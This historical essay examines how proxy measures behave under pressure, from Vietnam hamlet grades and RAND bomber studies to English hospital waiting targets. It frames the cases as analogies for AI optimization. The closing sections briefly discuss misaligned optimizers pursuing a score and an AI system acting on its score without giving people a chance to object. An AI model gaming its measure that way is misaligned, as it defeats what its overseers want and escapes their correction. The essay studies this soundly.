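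The general could count night patrols instead. Officers who wanted a high count would all send out ten, so he would learn nothing about where the guerrillas were strong, but the officers would be doing what he wanted. He would do best to reward officers for night patrols and keep the security score for his own use, as long as they believed the score had no effect on their careers.

### The Second World War and Vietnam

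Blanken and Lepore contrast the Second World War with Vietnam, and their distinction fits a difference between the two wars. In Europe, armies usually gained ground by defeating the forces that held it, so ground gained was a fair sign of progress. An officer who wanted credit for it had to do roughly what his superiors wanted, and he couldn't pretend for long to hold a town. Vietnam had no front line, and an officer could report bodies that nobody else would see.

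But the two wars differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show that the choice of measure made the difference. Most Americans who fought in the Second World War served until it ended, so they could only go home by winning it, whereas officers in Vietnam had short tours and more reason to care about quick results.

Enemy losses were also hard to count in the Second World War, even though it had a clear front line. On 15 September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the British claimed to have shot down 185 German aircraft, about three times the actual number. Several pilots could fire at the same aircraft and each honestly claim it, so the error need not have come from anyone trying to raise a score.

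A better test would keep the war and the army the same and change only the measure. The Hamlet Evaluation System comes close, because American officers in Vietnam also supplied its figures.

### Grades for every hamlet

The American mission in Saigon started the system in January 1967 at McNamara's request. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded all the hamlets there. Province-level advisers reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where staff entered them into a computer.

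The form covered 35 topics, including guerrilla attacks, defence plans, schools, medical care, drinking water and Viet Cong tax collection. The adviser graded each of the main indicators from A to E. A hamlet with an overall A was completely pacified, while pacification had only begun in one with a D. Hamlets under enemy control were labelled VC.

To average the grades, analysts turned them into numbers, from 5 for A to 1 for E. A hamlet with a D for everything to do with security and a B for everything to do with development would score 3, the same as a hamlet with a C throughout. That score would mislead anyone who used it to decide where it was safe to travel, even if every adviser had graded honestly.

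Critics soon complained that advisers were under pressure to report progress. Each adviser was grading a programme he was there to help, and falling grades could look like his own failure. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, calls the system "highly controversial at the time". Hunt, in *New Directions*, a chapter on pacification, writes that officials in the Nixon White House later considered the findings vague and knew that claims based on the scores met with scepticism.

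### Asking the villagers

The army hired a private company, the Simulmatics Corporation, to find out how far the grades could be trusted. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports on the fieldwork, which began in August 1967. Teams of American officers and civilians questioned the advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials of 106 hamlets. The teams and the students kept apart so that local people would not connect them.

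The researchers used the interviews to grade the same hamlets in three ways: from the residents' answers, from the hamlet chief's, and from their own judgement of both. They then calculated the correlation between each set of grades and the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that they showed no tendency to do so.

| Source compared with the adviser | All topics | Security | Development |
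|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet residents | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was a reasonably reliable guide to trends in security, but less clearly so for development. They said they had tested reliability, meaning agreement between observers, and not whether the grades were true, since nobody had true grades to compare them with.

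The correlation of 0.53 understates how well the advisers' grades tracked actual security, because the interviews contained errors too. If the advisers' and hamlet chiefs' grades each correlated at 0.73 with actual security, and their errors were unrelated, the two sets of grades would correlate with each other at 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. The sample also excluded hamlets in the two worst categories, E and VC, because they were too dangerous to visit. The system may have distinguished a safe hamlet from an enemy one more easily than a B from a C.

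But the errors were probably related. Of the 40 advisers, 18 named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, and 30 named the district chief. If a hamlet chief gave the adviser and the student the same overly favorable account, their grades would agree and both would be wrong. The researchers also used the chief's interview for their own grades, so those grades were not an independent check.

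The residents were the source least likely to share the chief's reasons for optimism. Their grades were within one letter of the advisers' in 68.9% of hamlets, barely more than the 66.8% expected by chance. Residents may have known little about security beyond their own homes, or may have thought it unwise to discuss guerrillas with a stranger. Either would make their grades less accurate, but wouldn't make the advisers' grades more reliable.

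### Advisers' careers and advisers' mistakes

Pool and colleagues also asked whether the grades affected advisers' careers. The officials who evaluated advisers all denied judging them by whether the grades rose or fell, although some considered whether an adviser completed the form conscientiously. Only one of the 40 advisers said that his evaluator's likely reaction affected the grades he gave. Two had felt pressure from a South Vietnamese district chief over particular hamlets, and both said they had resisted it. Senior officers showed little interest in the report, and only four of 18 provincial headquarters clearly stressed it to their advisers.

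These answers are weaker evidence than the confessions about the body count, because an officer who had inflated his grades had good reason to deny it while he was still in the job. The figures on changes in the grades are also less reassuring than the researchers thought when they argued that the increases were too small to suggest a habit of showing progress. The study's table, which covers about 15 provinces in three of the country's four military regions, contains about 60 monthly changes in a province's average, and more than 50 of them were increases. Security may have improved in 1967, but advisers may also have been slow to report bad news. Pool and colleagues conceded that downward movements might be going unreported.

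The pattern of errors suggests that advisers were misled more by ignorance than by ambition. They were no more optimistic about security than the other sources, and perhaps slightly less, but they were much more optimistic about development. If they had been inflating grades to win promotion, they would probably have started with security, which mattered most to their commanders. Instead, they erred on schools, welfare and local government, in which most of them had little training.

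The advisers' circumstances explain some of these mistakes. More than half spoke no Vietnamese, and a third had visited fewer than 60% of the hamlets they graded. Nine out of ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets came within one letter of the researchers' average grade for the district, compared with only two out of five advisers with 80 or more. The numbers are small, but an adviser with too many hamlets will make mistakes whether or not anyone rewards him.

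The study's advice is close to what Blanken and Lepore's model implies. Pool and colleagues wanted superiors to take the report more seriously, but they warned that advisers might hear this as "a call to show progress rather than reality". They therefore proposed that the army judge advisers on candour and accuracy, and that evaluators visit the districts themselves so as not to rely on the grades.

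### Factual questions and a hidden rule

In a revised system, whose records begin in July 1969, the adviser answered multiple-choice questions about facts instead of choosing a grade. One was what share of households needed help from others to subsist, with answers from none to nearly all. Another was whether any of the village's farmland lay uncultivated and, if so, whether poor security was the main reason.

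A computer then combined the answers into a single grade. The web page *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, which collects the system's manuals, lists a program called "Bayesian Score". Bayesian methods start with a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose that half of all hamlets are secure, and that guerrillas collect taxes in 10% of secure hamlets and 60% of insecure ones. If an adviser reports that they collected taxes in a certain hamlet, the probability that it is secure falls from 50% to

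0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 14%

The second answer might be that the village market is open, which is true of 70% of secure hamlets and 30% of insecure ones. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, the probability rises to 28%. The real program used five grades instead of two, and far more questions.

Headquarters reportedly did not tell advisers how the program weighed their answers. In the model, this keeps the information in the score intact, but an adviser who wants to turn a 3 into a 4 doesn't know which answer to change. Manheim and CNA both recommend secrecy for this reason. Factual questions also help, because a visitor can see whether a market is open, but nobody can prove that a C should have been a B.

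Neither change made cheating impossible. An adviser could guess without the formula that fewer guerrilla attacks meant a better grade, so he could still leave attacks out. Some questions, such as why land lay uncultivated, also depended on his judgement. Secrecy made it difficult to fine-tune answers for a better grade, but it did not stop advisers from being generally optimistic. It is also unclear how well headquarters kept the formula secret, since officers who saw many forms and the resulting grades could have worked out part of it.

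### Violence and control

Decades later, scholars used the surviving files for research. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) studied where armed groups kill civilians in a civil war by comparing how much control each side had over a place with the killings reported there.

Kalyvas and Kocher distinguished selective violence, aimed at particular people such as suspected informers, from indiscriminate violence such as shelling. The insurgents used selective violence mainly where they were the stronger side but did not have full control. Government and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas the insurgents dominated most. Both kinds were less common in the most contested areas, where one might expect the most violence. Kalyvas and Kocher had expected control to matter in this way, based on earlier theory. An insurgent group needs local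 people to tell it whom to kill, and they are reluctant to inform where the other side may soon return.

The results suggest that the grades contained real information. If advisers had filled in the forms at random, no pattern would have appeared, and general optimism could not easily have produced this one. An optimistic adviser would report both more government control and fewer killings, so the data would show violence rising steadily as control fell, but they show a dip in the contested areas.

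However, the same adviser supplied both halves of the comparison. He may have heard about a larger share of the killings in places with a functioning government office than in places where neither side kept order. If so, missing reports would explain part of the dip in contested areas. The study is better evidence that the grades could distinguish between kinds of hamlet than that the counts of killings were accurate.

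### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

The economists Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used the revised system to study the effect of bombing. Simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading, because planners bombed places where the guerrillas were already strong. If those places still had more guerrillas a year later, the bombing might not have been the cause.

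They found a way round this problem in the computer program, which gave each hamlet a continuous security score and then rounded it to a whole number. A hamlet at 3.49 became a 3 and one at 3.51 became a 4, although they were nearly identical. Planners saw the rounded grade, and an earlier version of the study, *Bombing the Way to State-Building?* (2016), explains that planners used the system's security scores to target air strikes. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were therefore more likely to be bombed than hamlets just above it, purely because of the rounding.

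Suppose there are 100 hamlets just below such a line and 100 just above it. Aircraft bomb 30 of those below and 20 of those above. A year later, guerrillas are active in 43 of the hamlets below and 40 of those above. Rounding led to 10 extra bombed hamlets and 3 extra hamlets with guerrillas. If rounding made no other difference, bombing brought guerrillas into about three in ten of the hamlets that were bombed because of rounding.

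Using the real data, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity. It also weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups.

Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of the boundary between two military regions. In the northern region, the US Marines put more emphasis on winning over the population, while the army to the south relied more on overwhelming firepower. They conclude that the army's approach "plausibly" increased insurgent attacks and worsened attitudes towards the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The caution is appropriate because two neighbouring regions could differ in other ways, whereas hamlets scoring 3.49 and 3.51 should not. In a research brief on the study, they add that their estimates cannot show whether the gentler approach would have served American aims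 better than staying out.

The study of bombing relies on advisers being unable to move a hamlet's score across a cutoff. An adviser who knew the scoring rule might have changed an answer to raise a 3.49 to a 3.51 and spare the hamlet. Hamlets just above the cutoff would then have been the ones with protective advisers, and no longer comparable with those just below. Keeping the rule secret made the grades harder to game, and so made them useful to economists almost fifty years later.

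Many of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the scores. An adviser who had just seen a hamlet bombed may have described it more gloomily, which would exaggerate the harm. Questions about facts limit this problem but do not remove it. The results about attitudes are less vulnerable to it because they come from a separate survey of the population.

If Dell and Querubin are right, the grades did harm without being false. Planners treated a hamlet's low grade as a reason to bomb it, and the bombing strengthened the insurgents, so the next grade would have confirmed the low one. Using the measure for control made its predictions come true, which is the reverse of what Goodhart's law leads people to expect.

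### Little pressure and no clear collapse

The hamlet grades pass the first check easily, since the files for 1967 to 1974 survive. On the second, they tracked security moderately well and development poorly. The larger American goal was a South Vietnamese state that could survive, but in 1975 that state fell to an invasion by the regular North Vietnamese army. The grades could be accurate in every hamlet and still miss the risk of such an invasion, because the form covered guerrillas, schools and drinking water.

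The grades differ most from the body count on the third check. In 1967, advisers' careers seem to have depended little on the grades, and most of their superiors paid little attention to the report. Pressure may have grown later, as Washington relied more on pacification to justify withdrawing its troops, but Pool and colleagues did their interviews too early to detect it. On the fourth check, the errors the study could explain came from workload, language and dependence on local officials, all of which would have existed without any pressure.

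The system shows that officers in the same army, in the same war, could produce a fairly informative measure when they had less to gain from a high number. It therefore doesn't prove that a measure can withstand heavy pressure. The revised version is more interesting because its designers tried to protect it from the people who filled it in. But their precautions would only count as a success if advisers had wanted to cheat, and nobody measured how many did.

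## What defence analysts themselves wrote about bad measures

The designers of the hamlet system tried to stop the people who supplied a measure from distorting it. Other American defence analysts had been working since the 1940s on the prior question of whether they had chosen the right measure at all, which they called the criterion problem. Some Cold War analysts wrote at length about maximizing a number and forgetting what it stood for, a mistake that Cold War analysts as a group have a reputation for making. Their predecessors had already encountered it in the Second World War.

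### Guns on merchant ships

Operations research began in that war, when scientists helped commanders make better use of the ships, aircraft and weapons they already had. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes a dispute that lasted nearly a year over whether anti-aircraft guns on British merchant ships in the Mediterranean were worth having. Enemy aircraft had seriously damaged many of the ships, so the British fitted some with guns. The guns were expensive and were also needed elsewhere, and the crews had little training. They shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks.

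The analysts then realised that they were using the wrong measure. The guns were meant to protect ships, so they compared ships that fired with ships that had no gun or did not use it. In low-level attacks, about 8% of bombs hit the ships that fired and 13% hit the others. The bombers sank about 10% of the ships that fired and 25% of the rest. Gunners who almost never hit a plane could still spoil the pilot's aim. Morse and Kimball considered the guns worth their cost if they more than halved a ship's chance of sinking, and by these figures the guns did.

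The comparison may overstate how much the guns helped, because a crew that did not see a bomber coming could not fire at it, and its ship was also an easier target. Some of the difference between 10% and 25% may therefore come from surprise. But the 4% figure would have been misleading even if the guns had saved fewer ships than the analysts thought, because it did not account for bombs that missed.

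Morse and Kimball also used the number of ships saved to compare the ways Britain could use aircraft against German submarines, or U-boats, in the last six months of 1942.

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Protecting convoys under threat | 30 |
| Escorting every convoy all the time | 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | 1 |

The bombing raids sank no submarines in port, so a commander who counted only sunk submarines would have valued them at nothing. But by delaying repairs, they deprived the Germans of about 15 months of submarine patrols. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the 1,100 flights saved about 12 ships. US Navy analysts wrote in *ASW Part II* that antisubmarine warfare was "not an end in itself" but a means of keeping the sea open for transport. According to the Naval Submarine League's *World War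 II Operations Research*, Thomas Edison had concluded during the First World War that sinking submarines was only one way to save merchant ships, but the navy seems to have forgotten his work.

A measure can also be accurate but irrelevant to the decision. Early in the war, some merchant ships carried nets to stop torpedoes. The nets stopped 85% of one kind of torpedo, which made up about 60% of the German supply, and 20% of another kind, which made up about 40%. Overall, they stopped about 59% of the torpedoes that hit them. Because they covered only three-quarters of the ship, they gave it 44% protection. By the time the Allies had fitted about 590 ships, only ten had been torpedoed with their nets in use. The nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships and had cost about twice as much as those ships and their cargoes.

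Morse and Kimball warned that choosing a unit can settle the answer in advance, and that some important things, such as morale, cannot be expressed as numbers. They advised treating two options as equal unless one was better by a factor of about three. By that rule, the table gives no reason to prefer patrols in the Bay of Biscay to constant escorts.

### Paxson's bombers

Wartime analysts could try a recommendation and soon see whether fewer ships sank. Their successors at RAND, which the US Army Air Forces set up after the war, advised on weapons that might stay in service for fifteen years, and they could not check their answers against an actual atomic war. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) describes how badly one of their first large studies went.

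The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed a mathematical science of warfare, in which analysts would calculate the "military worth" of a weapon as its return minus its cost. Edwin Paxson, who had worked with Weaver during the war, tried to put this into practice. From 1947 he led a RAND study of how to attack the Soviet Union with atomic bombs. His team looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a first strike, given a fixed amount of money and bomb material. By March 1950 the study covered some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

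Paxson used three ratios to choose among bombers: damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. The first two favoured a bomber weighing about 107,000 pounds, and the third favoured one weighing about 170,000 pounds. Both were turboprops, propeller aircraft that were cheaper than jets.

The ratios were precise but left out a good deal. Paxson assumed a single strike, so his analysis gave no further value to a bomber that came home. In a detailed critique, General George Kenney's staff at the Air University argued that jets would probably have won the comparison if the bombers had flown several missions, and that jets would be more efficient with a larger budget. President Truman had proposed $14.3 billion for defence in the 1950 budget year, but after the Korean War began in June 1950, the Defense Department's budget for the next year rose to more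 than $47 billion.

Parts of the model also differed greatly from combat experience. For one common position in an air battle, Paxson and a colleague calculated that an interceptor had a 60% chance of shooting down a bomber. The rate in the Second World War had been 2%.

Watts thinks the Air Force was right to reject the turboprops and buy jets, partly because one of those jets, the B-52, is still flying. This is weak evidence, because the Soviet Union's Tu-95, a much larger turboprop, has also been flying since the 1950s. The Air Force was not neutral either, since it had ordered its first jet bombers in 1948. The objection about second missions is stronger, because it does not depend on how long any aircraft lasted.

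Paxson's study is closer to what worries AI researchers than any story about nail quotas or body counts. A team searched a very large number of options for the highest score, and the winner was a bomber suited to the one mission the score covered. Nobody lied or earned a bonus. But the ratios ignored second missions from the start, so a comparison of only three bombers could have led to the same mistake.

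### The criterion problem

RAND economists criticised this way of choosing weapons. In January 1951 six of them wrote *What Is the Best System?*, the earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts knows of. They argued that the best weapon is the one that adds most to society's welfare after subtracting all its costs, and that nobody knows how to measure either quantity. Analysts therefore have to use a more limited test, and choosing it requires judgement.

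They also explained why ratios like Paxson's tend to pick the wrong system. Repeatedly doubling one input, such as the weight of the aircraft, rarely doubles the result each time. A weapon also uses several scarce resources at once, so a designer who maximises damage per pound of aircraft will waste money, crews or bomb material.

Charles Hitch, who led RAND's economics division, brought the problem to a wider audience. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually "solved" the problem by assuming "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind" or, if several came to mind, by trying them all and compromising. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a comment on another analyst's address, he agreed that the most common fallacies in operations research came from the choice of criteria.

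Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, devoted a chapter to bad measures. The first error they list is overlooking the absolute size of a gain or cost, as happens when options are compared by ratio. McKean later illustrated this with two invented bombing systems, one that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The ratio favours the first system, which destroys 10 targets per billion dollars compared with 4 for the second, but it might just "invite and lose a war inexpensively".

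The ratio would be a good guide if twenty copies of the cheap system could destroy 200 targets for $20 billion. But the first copy may have hit the easiest targets, leaving harder ones for the other nineteen. Maximizing the number of targets destroyed is no better, because it favours the larger system regardless of cost. The usual remedy is to fix either the task or the budget before comparing systems. Neither ratio shows whether the task should be to destroy 10 targets or 200, so somebody still has to decide that.

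Suboptimization means finding the best answer to one part of a problem by a test that suits that part. Convoys are an example. Morse and Kimball found that a U-boat attack sank about the same number of ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so each ship was safer in a large convoy. The Allies therefore made their convoys larger. But suppose that large convoys take longer to assemble and unload. In an invented example, a fleet starts with 1,000 ships and gets no new ones, and every ship that completes a crossing delivers one cargo.

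| | Small convoys | Large convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Ships lost per crossing | 3% | 1% |
| Crossings a year | 10 | 8 |
| Cargoes delivered in one year | 8,490 | 7,650 |
| Cargoes delivered in three years | 19,370 | 21,220 |

An escort commander who wants the fewest losses per crossing will choose large convoys, while a supply officer who wants the most cargo this year will choose small ones. Both are honest and calculate correctly, but which is right depends on how long the war lasts.

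Nobody can solve the whole problem at once. McKean (1957), in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures*, explained that governments have to divide problems into manageable parts, which may then have inconsistent criteria. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, added that there is no essential difference between means and ends. A safe crossing is an end for the escort commander but a means for an army waiting in Britain. Hitch wanted analysts to help clarify the higher objectives instead of just accepting the ones they were given.

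### Wohlstetter's air bases

One RAND study became famous because its authors changed the question they had been given. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases for its bombers. Congress had just authorised $1.5 billion for the bases. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, found the request so tedious that he nearly turned it down.

Wohlstetter saw that the Air Force needed to know how many of its bombers would survive an attack and still reach their targets. Judging bases by the cost of getting a bomber to its target favours those close to the Soviet Union, because the flight is short, but Soviet bombers also have a short flight to those bases. If an attack destroys 80 of 100 bombers at such a base, the short flight helps only the other 20.

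Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues finished the study in 1954. They compared four ways of operating the bomber force planned for 1956 to 1961: from advanced overseas bases, from intermediate overseas bases, from the United States with refuelling in the air, and from the United States with refuelling on the ground at overseas bases. They recommended the last, because bombers would spend little time within easy reach of a Soviet attack and the Air Force would need fewer expensive tankers than if it refuelled every bomber in flight.

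Edward Quade, a RAND mathematician, later credited the study by Wohlstetter's team with making the bomber force safer and saving $1 billion in construction. He was praising his own institution, but the team had also given some 92 briefings to the Air Force, testing its reasoning on the people who would have to use it.

Bomber survival was a better measure for deterrence than distance or cost alone, but the recommended defences were useful only for a short time. A 1954 RAND paper argued that the Soviets, unless they were desperate or bungling, would attack only if they were highly confident of destroying most of the American bomber force. It concluded that a modest number of intercontinental missiles could give them that confidence even if the Air Force carried out all of RAND's recommendations. Radar near the targets might give only about three minutes' warning. Survival was still a relevant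 measure against missiles, but bases that scored well in 1956 might score badly a few years later.

### Assured destruction

Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller under McNamara in 1961, and Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, later headed the Systems Analysis office. They had to say how many nuclear weapons were enough to deter a Soviet attack. Nobody could measure deterrence, so McNamara's Pentagon used a proxy called assured destruction, the ability to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union even after a Soviet surprise attack.

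In early 1965 McNamara put this level at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. *How Much Is Enough?*, a 1971 book by Enthoven and his former colleague K. Wayne Smith, gives the estimates behind such figures, for a Soviet population of 247 million in 1972.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
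|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The curve flattens because the first warheads destroy the largest cities and later ones hit smaller places. Going from 100 warheads to 200 adds 13 percentage points to the share of industry destroyed, while going from 400 to 800 adds only one. Enthoven and Smith used this to explain why the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 41 missile submarines and about 500 bombers. More would have added too little to justify the cost.

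The percentages therefore reflect the shape of the curve more than anything known about Soviet leaders. Nobody knew whether the threat of losing 20% of the population would deter them where 15% would not. The measure was useful in budget disputes because it gave McNamara a reason to refuse requests for more missiles.

It did not describe how the United States planned to fight. The strategic scholar Desmond Ball and others have shown that American war plans in the 1960s aimed many weapons at military targets such as bomber bases and missile sites. The Pentagon also studied the opposite aim of protecting Americans. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls analysing the full range of programmes for limiting damage to the United States from a nuclear attack.

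Hardly anyone optimized assured destruction. It was a threshold, and a force that had passed it got no credit for being able to kill more people. If officers had been rewarded for each additional percentage point, they would have had reason to move weapons from airfields to cities. The armed services did have an incentive to be pessimistic about how many weapons would survive, because a lower estimate justified buying more. But the threshold can't explain most of the growth in the American arsenal, which by Watts's figures went from 299 atomic bombs at the end of 1950 to more than 22,000 nuclear weapons in 1961, before McNamara adopted the measure.

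### The Systems Analysis office and Vietnam

Enthoven and Smith write that their systems analysis office had no prominent part in Vietnam. People often assume that systems analysis ran the war, because McNamara ran both the war and the Pentagon, but Enthoven and Smith write that the war suffered from too little analysis rather than too much. By their account, nobody systematically compared what different kinds of military operation cost and achieved, because the president and his advisers did not want the quarrel this would have caused with the armed services.

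Records from the war support what the two former officials said about attrition in 1971, though they had an obvious reason to say it. In its monthly reports, the office questioned both the body count and the idea that more American effort would bring greater enemy losses. In May 1967 Enthoven advised McNamara against sending 200,000 more troops. He wrote that, on the most optimistic assumptions, they would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, about 400 more than the enemy could replace. At that rate, it would take ten years to wipe the enemy out.

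Enthoven argued against attrition using its own measure, enemy losses. At 400 losses a week, the enemy would lose about 208,000 men in ten years, but only if it kept fighting on the same terms throughout. His objections suggest that the office did not invent the strategy, but they don't show that its analysis made much difference. McNamara resisted the full troop request, yet American forces kept searching for enemy units to destroy.

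### Judgement and calculation

Criticism of the analysts predates the Vietnam War. In 1948, while RAND was still working on the bomber study, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan warned in a RAND paper that nobody could define military worth without considering the whole social process in which military action takes place. James Schlesinger, who worked at RAND and later became secretary of defense, wrote in 1967 that "adequate measures of merit have yet to be devised" for most higher-level problems. He expected the subjective part of such measures to remain large even if they improved.

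P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist who had helped found operations research, criticised American nuclear strategists in a 1961 essay for imagining an enemy who was both extremely capable and ready to accept enormous risks for a military advantage. The criticism applies to some extent to Wohlstetter's work. A planner who measures a force by how much of it survives the worst attack will keep finding reasons to spend more, however unlikely that attack is.

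In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), the historian Paul Erickson and five co-authors argue that many Cold War thinkers tried to replace judgement with formal rules that any person or machine could follow. This describes Weaver's science of warfare and Paxson's equations well, but it describes Hitch poorly, since he insisted that no rule could choose the criterion. In 1952, RAND's managers gave up trying to create a science of warfare.

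Some analysts recognized the problem, but by Hitch's account narrow optimizers were still common. He complained in 1953 that analysts usually took the first measure that came to mind. The Air Force rejected Paxson's bombers but soon embraced his method. Watts reports that many airmen saw how useful its "apparent scientific rigor" could be in competing with the navy for money. That gave them little reason to repeat the economists' warnings.

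The analysts also examined means more closely than ends. Wohlstetter's team questioned the Air Force's choice of bases but accepted its wartime aim of destroying Soviet industry. Hitch's essay on objectives encouraged analysts to question such aims too, but an adviser whose client is the Air Force can do so only to a limited extent.

### Nuclear strategists as misaligned optimizers

AI safety writing seems to contain little that directly compares nuclear strategists with misaligned optimizers, systems that pursue a measure at the expense of what people want. The closest common story is about McNamara and his numbers, but it concerns Vietnam rather than nuclear strategy. Paxson's search through 400,000 combinations could support the comparison. Assured destruction could not, because the Pentagon used it to decide when to stop adding nuclear forces.

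Even Paxson's case differs from that of an AI system that acts on its own score, because he could only make a recommendation and his assumptions were written down. Kenney's staff could see that the study assigned no value to a returning bomber, and the Air Force could refuse to buy the aircraft. Such an AI system gives people no similar chance to object unless its designers build one in.

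## Whether the cases show that optimization pressure breaks proxies

Writers who compare AI systems with Soviet factories or American officers seldom spell out their argument. It needs four premises:

1. In the historical episodes, pressure on a proxy broke it.
2. The cause was optimization as such, and not something peculiar to the people involved.
3. A stronger optimizer breaks proxies more badly.
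4. Training an AI system is optimization, and very strong optimization.

If all four hold, developers should expect training to break the proxies they give it.

The historical record only partly supports the claim that optimization pressure breaks proxies. Pressure did distort field officers' body counts, Soviet plan reports, the Washington theft figures and the Texarkana test scores. It did not cause the trouble with British money or Ford's small-car research, and the network said to have learned the weather may never have existed. The hamlet grades stayed fairly accurate, but they were under little pressure.

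### Why people retell failures

Writers don't tell stories about nail factories that received a target and made the right nails. If a government sets 1,000 targets and 20 fail in memorable ways, writers will retell those 20 whether the other 980 worked well or mostly failed too. The stories show that targets can fail but not how often, and predicting what will happen to the next proxy requires knowing how often.

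The Soviet system also had successes that the nail story leaves out. Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that the Soviet Union industrialised a backward economy while it governed by targets, although targets were only one part of how it did so.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Officials advertise the targets they have met, and a well-hidden fraud looks like a success. To avoid both problems, a researcher has to choose a target without regard to its outcome and measure something besides the target. Several teams have done this for waiting times in English hospitals.

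### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the English health department published star ratings for each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals. Managers who missed the main targets risked dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such system, so Bevan and Hood could use them for comparison. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In English emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004.

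The rated organisations supplied much of this data themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. In the partial checks that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Three of 41 trusts had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, which in some cases left a suspicious spike of calls at the eight-minute limit. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

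Patients' reports suggest that the gains were partly real. The share who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% to 77% in two years, and patients had nothing to gain from reporting shorter stays. But the official figure reached 96%, and the 19-point gap suggests that hospitals overstated their performance, unless many patients misremembered. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the official improvement was genuine.

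Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 English trusts between 2003 and 2006 to test whether the four-hour target led to gaming or to neglect of work it did not cover. These side effects correspond roughly to false reporting and distorted action. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of either side effect. Becker's Hospital Review reports a smaller study of 15 emergency departments over the same years, in which admissions, deaths in the department and return visits within a week did not change.

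These results are consistent with the incidents that Bevan and Hood describe. Harm at one eye clinic would not change a national average, and the harm there involved a different target. Similarly, in a debate reported by Medical Xpress (2017), the public health consultant Peter Campbell called target-driven behaviour a cause of the scandal over poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. He may be right about that trust even if most hospitals met the target without such harm.

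The most detailed evidence on patients' health comes from Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. They had records of 15 million visits between 2011 and 2013, according to NBER's summary, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. A graph of these waits has a large spike at the four-hour target. They had no control group, because the target applied across England, and no systematic data on waits from before it.

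Without a target, the number of visits ending in each ten-minute interval should change smoothly, so the excess of visits ending just before four hours shows how many patients the hospitals hurried. In an invented example, 1,000 patients would have left shortly before the limit anyway, and the target leads another 500 to leave then instead of later. If 2% of the 1,000 and 3% of the 500 would normally die within 30 days, a researcher expects 35 deaths. If only 31 die, hurrying saved four people. The calculation assumes that hospitals did not choose healthier patients to hurry, and the recorded characteristics of the real patients supported that assumption.

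Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, or 8%, and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. By one year, the reduction in deaths had shrunk to 3%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, apparently in some cases only to end the recorded wait, which raised the government's payments for inpatients by about 5%. The target therefore distorted medical decisions, but patients still benefited. The reduction in deaths varied with the severity of patients' conditions, as did the reduction in waits. It did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. Shorter waits are therefore a more likely explanation for the fall in deaths than extra admissions, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

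Studies of planned treatment are less consistent. OHE (2016), a seminar paper from the Office of Health Economics, describes research that compared changes in England and Scotland. The English sanctions cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by six or seven percentage points, and a follow-up study found no rise in deaths or readmissions. But OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports that shorter average waits were associated with more readmissions in data from 161 trusts. The Scottish comparison is better evidence about the targets, since trusts with short waits may also differ in other ways.

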